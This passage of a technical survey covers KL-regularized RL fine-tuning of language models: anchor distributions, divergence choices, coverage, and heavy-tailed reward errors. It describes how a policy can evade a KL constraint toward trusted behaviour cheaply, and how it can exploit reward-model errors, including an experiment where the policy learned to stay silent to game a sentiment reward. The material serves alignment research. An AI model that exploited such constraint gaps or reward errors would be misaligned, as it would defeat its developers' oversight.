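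The same is true of several other divergences. Wang and colleagues show that, for a class that includes forward KL and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a reply's reward at the optimum is an increasing function of π(y)/π_ref(y), plus a constant. Two replies with equal rewards therefore have the same ratio of policy probability to anchor probability.

The divergence matters more when rewards differ. In the earlier example of two replies that are equally likely under the anchor, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, reverse KL makes the better reply about 10^43 times as likely, while forward KL makes it only about 200 times as likely. The forward-KL policy still gives the better reply 99.5% of the time, but it would occasionally sample the other one.

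The anchor–reward identity also fails under forward KL, because the bonus needed to imitate a new anchor depends on the original reward and on Λ. Putting MARA's rewards into the forward-KL formula for the running example overshoots the correction, giving C about 60% and A only 23%. However, GX-Chen and colleagues report even coverage of good outputs with both penalties in their simulations, and the forward-KL version of MARA did best in the chat experiment.

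### Methods that credit mass-covering divergences

Li, Zhou and colleagues blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity in RLVR. Their method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers per prompt from the starting model to find the prompts it already solves reliably. On those prompts, training uses only a forward-KL or JS loss, calculated on the starting model's stored correct answers. On the rest, training uses only the reward.

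The solved prompts have no reward term, so the objection about moving targets does not apply to them. The forward-KL loss trains the policy to imitate the starting model's correct answers, which is true forward-KL matching. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the method by training Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries on BIRD. The first column scores the single answer the model gives when it always takes the likeliest token. Spider is another database benchmark, and the math column averages results at 8 to 64 attempts on six sets of problems. All figures are percentages.

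| Method | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, forward and reverse KL score almost the same at 16 attempts. The large differences are on tasks outside the training data, where the reverse-KL model lost skills that DPH-RL kept. DPH-RL also differs from the reverse-KL baseline in where its answers come from and how it divides the prompts. The results support rehearsing old correct answers, but they don't isolate the effect of the divergence.

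*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the gains of its method, DMPO, to mass-covering behavior. Within each group of sampled answers, DMPO gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the answer's reward and T is a temperature. It compares these targets with the policy's relative preferences, based on average log-probability per token, and adds the squared difference to the GRPO loss.

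DMPO's target leaves out the anchor, so equally good answers in a group get equal targets. This is much closer to MARA's change of target than to a change of divergence. For stability, DMPO minimizes squared error instead of forward KL. The DMPO paper reports lower entropy than GRPO's and does not directly count different solutions.

DMPO's main evidence is solution quality on hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes. On problems presented as images, its solutions averaged 43.1% of a reference solver's quality, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. On text problems, the figures were 43.9% and 40.1%. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. An ablation compares squared error with JS divergence, but its rows appear to mix image and text benchmark results, so we can't tell from it which measure works better.

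### Do these claims conflict?

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the divergence because it holds the target fixed and trains towards it with a family of divergences that runs from forward KL to reverse KL. The target is the base model with every incorrect answer removed, so correct answers keep their original proportions. The ordinary reverse-KL optimum also converges to this target as β approaches zero.

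The task was to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. Training started from a 7-billion-parameter prover, and each model was tested with 256 attempts at each of 200 held-out problems. Models trained with divergences near forward KL solved the most problems across all 256 attempts, while those trained with divergences near reverse KL were the most accurate on a single attempt. Across all 256 attempts, the starting model solved at least as many problems as the models trained closer to reverse KL. The target was the same throughout, so the choice of divergence affects where training ends up in practice.

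This is consistent with the formulas for the optimum. A sufficiently flexible policy that fully minimized either KL would reach the same target, but a real network has limited flexibility and training stops early. GX-Chen and colleagues also state on their project page that the regularizer determines both the target and the divergence that training minimizes. A strong reverse-KL penalty can also protect coverage. In the Lean experiment, GRPO with β = 0.1 made only three previously solvable problems unsolvable, the same number as with a divergence close to forward KL.

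The methods differ in which proportions they aim for among equally good answers, and this matters as much as the divergence.

| Method | Intended proportions of equally good answers | How training measures the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| RL with a reverse-KL penalty | The anchor's | Reverse KL |
| RL with a forward-KL penalty | The anchor's | No fixed target to match |
| MARA with reverse KL | Equal | Reverse KL |
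| DPH-RL on solved prompts | The starting model's | Forward KL or JS |
| DMPO's added loss | Equal within each sampled group | Squared error |
| Kruszewski and colleagues | The base model's | Forward KL to reverse KL |

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) lets the policy concentrate its probability freely among replies to which the reference model assigns high probability, and pulls it back towards them only when correcting errors. This keeps those replies available but doesn't preserve how often the policy gives each one.

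The remaining disagreement is about the target distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that filtering the base model preserves its diversity, and they attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence used to approximate the filtered model. GX-Chen and colleagues think the proportions inherited from the base model are part of the problem. If the base model gives A 12 times as often as C, a model that perfectly matches the filtered model under forward KL will do the same, while MARA is designed to make A and C equally frequent.

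## What should the anchor encode?

Researchers have wanted the anchor to capture behavior that people trust, cover the good replies, limit the damage from reward errors, represent uncertainty accurately, and reflect the spread of human views. No single distribution does all of these well. A wide anchor helps with coverage and variety, while a narrow one can be safer.

### Trusted behavior

If the anchor assigns zero probability to an action, any policy with finite KL divergence from the anchor does too. An anchor that exactly matched a trusted person would therefore rule out anything that person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection becomes unreliable when the anchor is only a learned imitation of the person.

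Part of the problem is the direction of the KL. Imitation training keeps the KL from the person to the anchor small, so the anchor gives reasonable probability to whatever the person does, but it may also give some probability to things the person never does. Suppose the person never takes a harmful action but the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. If a policy copies the imitator, the KL from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the KL from the policy to the person is infinite.

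Their main theorem, which concerns new situations, assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator whose prior covers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant with a slightly longer program, in which the person behaves identically until some new event occurs and then starts pursuing near-maximal reward. Both fit the past data equally well, because the event has never occurred.

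If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must assign this kind of hypothesis about a millionth of the total weight. A policy can then switch to near-maximal reward with a one-time increase in KL divergence of at most about 14 nats. At β = 0.05, an extra reward of 0.7 would offset the penalty. The size of this increase doesn't depend on how careful the person is or how long the policy keeps acting. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this is extraordinarily slow.

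They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher, the base model played a student, and a sentiment classifier rewarded the policy for positive replies from the student. The base model was also the anchor, with a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats of KL for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few turns, because the base model readily continues a silence once it has started. GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and rated the base model's teacher above the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and above the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

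A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the anchor does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the policy is probably further from human behavior than from the anchor. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose, even though the KL per token was lower. Developers of systems that perform long tasks should therefore track total KL.

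The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can steer an imitator into a simple, unnatural pattern with little KL divergence, but it doesn't show that near-maximal reward generally comes from simple behavior. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian imitator.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as an alternative anchor. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person being imitated gives it. If three plausible models give an action 10%, 2% and 0%, their average is 4%, but the pessimistic imitator gives it zero. The probabilities across all actions then usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If one of the plausible models is correct, a policy's KL from this anchor is at least as large as its KL from the person being imitated, so limiting the first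 also limits the second.

Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on this approach where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also acknowledge that staying close to human behavior could limit a system capable of doing better.

### Coverage of good replies

A trustworthy anchor is of little use if it almost never produces the replies worth learning. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage of high-quality replies is necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed. It also shows that ordinary next-token training tends to improve coverage, which favors anchors that keep the breadth of pretraining.

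Theorists measure coverage with the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), which is how many times as often a policy gives a reply as the anchor does. For a policy that always gives the same reply, the KL from the anchor is the log of this ratio for that reply.

| Policy in the running example | Ratio to the anchor | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Always answers C | 20 | 3.0 |
| Always gives a one-in-a-million reply | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

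*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to compare DPO with online RL, in which the policy generates new replies during training. It proves that DPO can guarantee a good result only if the ratio is bounded for every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. This condition is practically useless for text, because even a uniform anchor over 20-token replies with a 50,000-token vocabulary allows ratios of about 10^94.

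DPO needs such a strong condition because its loss depends only on the recorded replies. In the running example, suppose DPO has reached the tilted distribution and then halves the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Their ratios stay the same, so the loss does too, but half of the probability is now on text outside the data. If that text's total probability under the anchor is one in a billion, the policy's KL rises from 0.06 to about 9.7 nats. Song and colleagues prove that a similar failure is possible even when the implicit reward is almost exact on the anchor's replies.

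Online RL measures the KL on the policy's own samples, so the penalty applies to this kind of drift. It needs only local coverage, which bounds the ratio of policy to anchor probabilities for policies within a certain KL of the anchor. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL from the anchor is at most 2R/β. This bound can be very loose. It is 200 nats when R = 5 and β = 0.05, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the probability ratio can grow exponentially with the KL.

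HyPO is a compromise that adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled samples to the DPO loss. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL from 69 to 49 nats. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger total penalty.

### A penalty that takes coverage more seriously

The table above also shows why the KL penalty can be too weak. A policy that always gives the one-in-a-million reply has 50,000 times worse coverage than one that always answers C, but its KL is less than five times as large. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio z = π(y)/π_ref(y) rather than with its logarithm. The paper's method, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z and clips extreme values.

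In one of their examples, an anchor gives a safe reply with a reward of 0.5 half the time, a bad reply 40% of the time, and two untested replies 5% of the time each. One untested reply is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless, with a reward of 0. The preference data contain neither, so training may mix up their rewards. If it does, the exact DPO policy at β = 0.1 gives the worthless reply 94% of the time. With χPO's penalty, the policy gives the worthless reply about 26% of the time and the safe reply 72%.

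Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs only single-policy coverage. If the anchor covers some good policy well, χPO can learn to do nearly as well as that policy, even if the anchor covers others badly. They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model and used GPT-4o to compare the results with a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
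|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

The methods are practically tied at the usual setting in the first row, but χPO tolerates long training and a small β much better. The same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO, so the comparison at β = 0.005 partly reflects a difference in penalty strength.

Better protection makes the policy depend more on what the anchor already covers. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty alone lets the policy produce a reply up to about 22,000 times as often as the anchor. With χPO the limit is roughly 11 times, so a good reply that is rare under the anchor stays rare under the policy. Among replies with equal rewards, χPO keeps the anchor's proportions, as the other divergences do.

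Later theory qualifies the case against KL. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning when success is measured on the KL-regularized objective. Huang and colleagues measure success by reward alone, so the results don't conflict. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes an earlier KL-regularized method that also needed only single-policy coverage. That method relied on pessimism, scoring replies cautiously where data are scarce. A KL penalty can therefore work with modest coverage if another part of the method handles uncertainty about the reward.

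### Protection against reward errors

Whether a KL penalty can contain reward errors depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose a reply from the anchor earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e^(−t) (light-tailed). A policy behaves like the anchor, except that a fraction 10/t of its replies earn a reward above t. This raises the average reward by at least 10 in every row of the table.

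| t | Share of replies above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The heavy tail lets a policy get the same gain with almost no KL by exploiting a more extreme error less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the KL is arbitrarily small. If true quality is light-tailed, the policy ends up no better than the anchor. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

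The sum Z in the tilted distribution is infinite for every β, so changing β can't solve the problem. A different anchor helps only if it makes replies with extreme errors exponentially rarer. Even a perfectly trustworthy or diverse anchor would fail if the reward were heavy-tailed under it.

Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. Real models also accept a limited number of tokens, so their rewards are bounded and can only be approximately heavy-tailed.

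Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. In practice, quality often falls under heavy optimization. They suspect that errors and quality are not independent, because features that fool the reward model may also make replies worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

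Developers could clip the reward, which removes extreme errors but also hides real differences when true outcomes are heavy-tailed, as in financial trading. They could also use a stronger divergence. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergence and prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the reward can rise. The order α of the divergence controls how heavily it penalizes large ratios. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches the KL, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), with χ² in its usual scaling. In the heavy-tailed example, the order-2 divergence rises from 11.5 to 18.4 as t increases, while the KL falls almost to zero.

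More caution can help or hurt, depending on how rewards are distributed. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose among sampled replies using a penalty that they adjust between KL and χ² for each prompt. They found that χ²-style caution wastes good candidates when high rewards are rare, but protects against errors when many candidates score near the maximum. They call the second case heavy-tailed, but their rewards are bounded, so their results don't test Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

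A developer can also build the caution into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained not to overestimate unfamiliar replies. Policies trained with it did better without a KL penalty than with one. This would free the anchor for other purposes. A pessimistic reward model could also help when the anchor is weak, because staying close to a poor anchor limits performance, but a smaller β lets the policy exploit reward errors (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, 2025).

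Closeness to the original anchor may matter less than the formulas imply. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) describes runs that repeatedly replaced the anchor with the current policy. These runs ended with reward model scores in about the same range as fixed-anchor runs, but with significantly higher true reward. The paper attributes the difference to the path of training, which is also the explanation given for the results on moving anchors in DPO.

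### Honest uncertainty

An anchor should also be less confident where it has less training data. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied simulated robots whose anchors were neural networks fitted to expert demonstrations. Each anchor described the next action as a bell curve, and these curves became extremely narrow away from the demonstrations. The anchors were therefore most confident where they had the least data.

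When the policy and the anchor are both bell curves, the KL between them includes the term (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²), where μ and μ₀ are their average actions and σ₀ is the anchor's spread. If the averages differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats when σ₀ = 0.1 and 1,250 nats when σ₀ = 0.01. The gradient grows by the same factor, which explains the unstable training described earlier.

A minimum spread keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward the anchor's poor actions in unfamiliar situations. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose spread grows with distance from its data. On a door-opening task, they compared anchors that had the same average actions and differed only in how the spread was estimated. Policies trained with the Gaussian process succeeded almost every time, while those trained with neural-network estimates, including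 estimates from groups of networks, succeeded at most 20% of the time.

The numerical explosion should be much milder for text. A language model assigns probabilities to discrete tokens, so the penalty depends on the log of a probability instead of a squared distance divided by a variance. Making a token 100 times rarer under the anchor adds only 4.6 nats to the penalty for sampling it. The policy also usually starts as a copy of the anchor, so the KL between them starts at zero.

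The same false confidence could still occur in an SFT language model, which might give nearly all its probability to one answer on a type of prompt that was rare in its training data. The KL penalty would then discourage better answers. But the robot experiments don't show how often this happens in language models, and a Gaussian process over actions is not a practical way to generate text.

One method for text measures uncertainty using the reward model's internal features instead of the anchor. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares a reply's features with those of the SFT model's replies and penalizes the reply if its features are unusual. Two replies with the same probability under the anchor can therefore receive different penalties.

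### The spread of human views

Suppose 70% of people hold one view and 30% hold another, and a developer wants the policy to produce them in those proportions. If the anchor already has the 70–30 split and raters prefer the majority view 70% of the time, training counts the majority twice. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the majority view 84% of the time.

The anchor can therefore encode the split between the two views only if the reward scores both equally. The reward can encode the split instead if the anchor gives both views equal probability and β = 1, which is the idea behind preference matching. Soft Preference Learning relaxes this condition by weighting entropy separately.

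The argument for using the anchor is that it can represent disagreement directly, while a reward model reduces everyone's judgments to one score. The earlier survey experiments suggest that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model realistic proportions of views, but ordinary instruction-tuned models often sample badly from distributions they can describe. A base model's proportions reflect how often people wrote something, not how many believe it. At a small β, even a tiny reward gap between the views overwhelms the anchor's proportions.

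The argument for using the reward is that developers can choose whose preferences to collect and how to weigh them. But when the anchor gives two outputs equal probability, an error in the reward can make the worse one more likely, as *GARDO* (2025) points out for image models. A single reward also can't represent preferences that form a cycle.

Nash learning handles such cycles, but it needs a broader anchor. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences don't come from a single reward, an anchor that covers only one winning policy is not enough. In their counterexample, a substantial error remains no matter how many preference pairs the learner collects from the anchor. To know whether a reply would win, the learner also needs data on the replies that might beat it. The anchor therefore has to cover more than the final policy will use, even when the preference data reflect the spread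 of views.

Developers could reasonably let the reward score qualities that most groups value, such as accuracy and clarity, and let the anchor set the proportions of different views. They would have to check that the reward model gives similar scores to equally good statements of each view.

### Where the aims collide

The two models from the earlier mixing example, one favoring A and the other C, show the conflict. The table compares their average, which preserves breadth, with the pessimistic imitator's rule of taking the lowest probability.

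| Outcome | First model | Second model | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.05 |
| B (good) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| C (good) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.05 |
| D (bad) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Ask for help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

If A and C express different legitimate views, the average represents both, while the pessimistic anchor nearly removes them and gives more than half its probability to asking for help. If the models are competing guesses about one trusted person, the average could give substantial probability to something that person would rarely do. The pessimistic anchor doesn't guarantee quality either, since D keeps its full 10% because both models make the same mistake.

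The right anchor therefore depends on why the models differ. Cohen and colleagues' demonstrator can be a group of randomly chosen people. With enough data, every plausible hypothesis would include the group's known disagreements, so taking the lowest probability would mostly preserve those disagreements and remove only the breadth that comes from not knowing what the group would do. An ordinary anchor can't separate disagreement from uncertainty, because a probability of 5% may mean that one person in 20 gives the reply or that the model is unsure whether anyone would.

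In unfamiliar situations, Rudner and colleagues want a wide anchor so that the policy can explore, but Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can exploit that width. The better choice depends mostly on how much harm a mistake can do. A simulated hand can fail to open a door thousands of times with little harm, and a checker can reject a wrong proof. But an agent that can send payments or delete files may do irreversible harm on its first attempt, so asking for help is better than exploring in that case.
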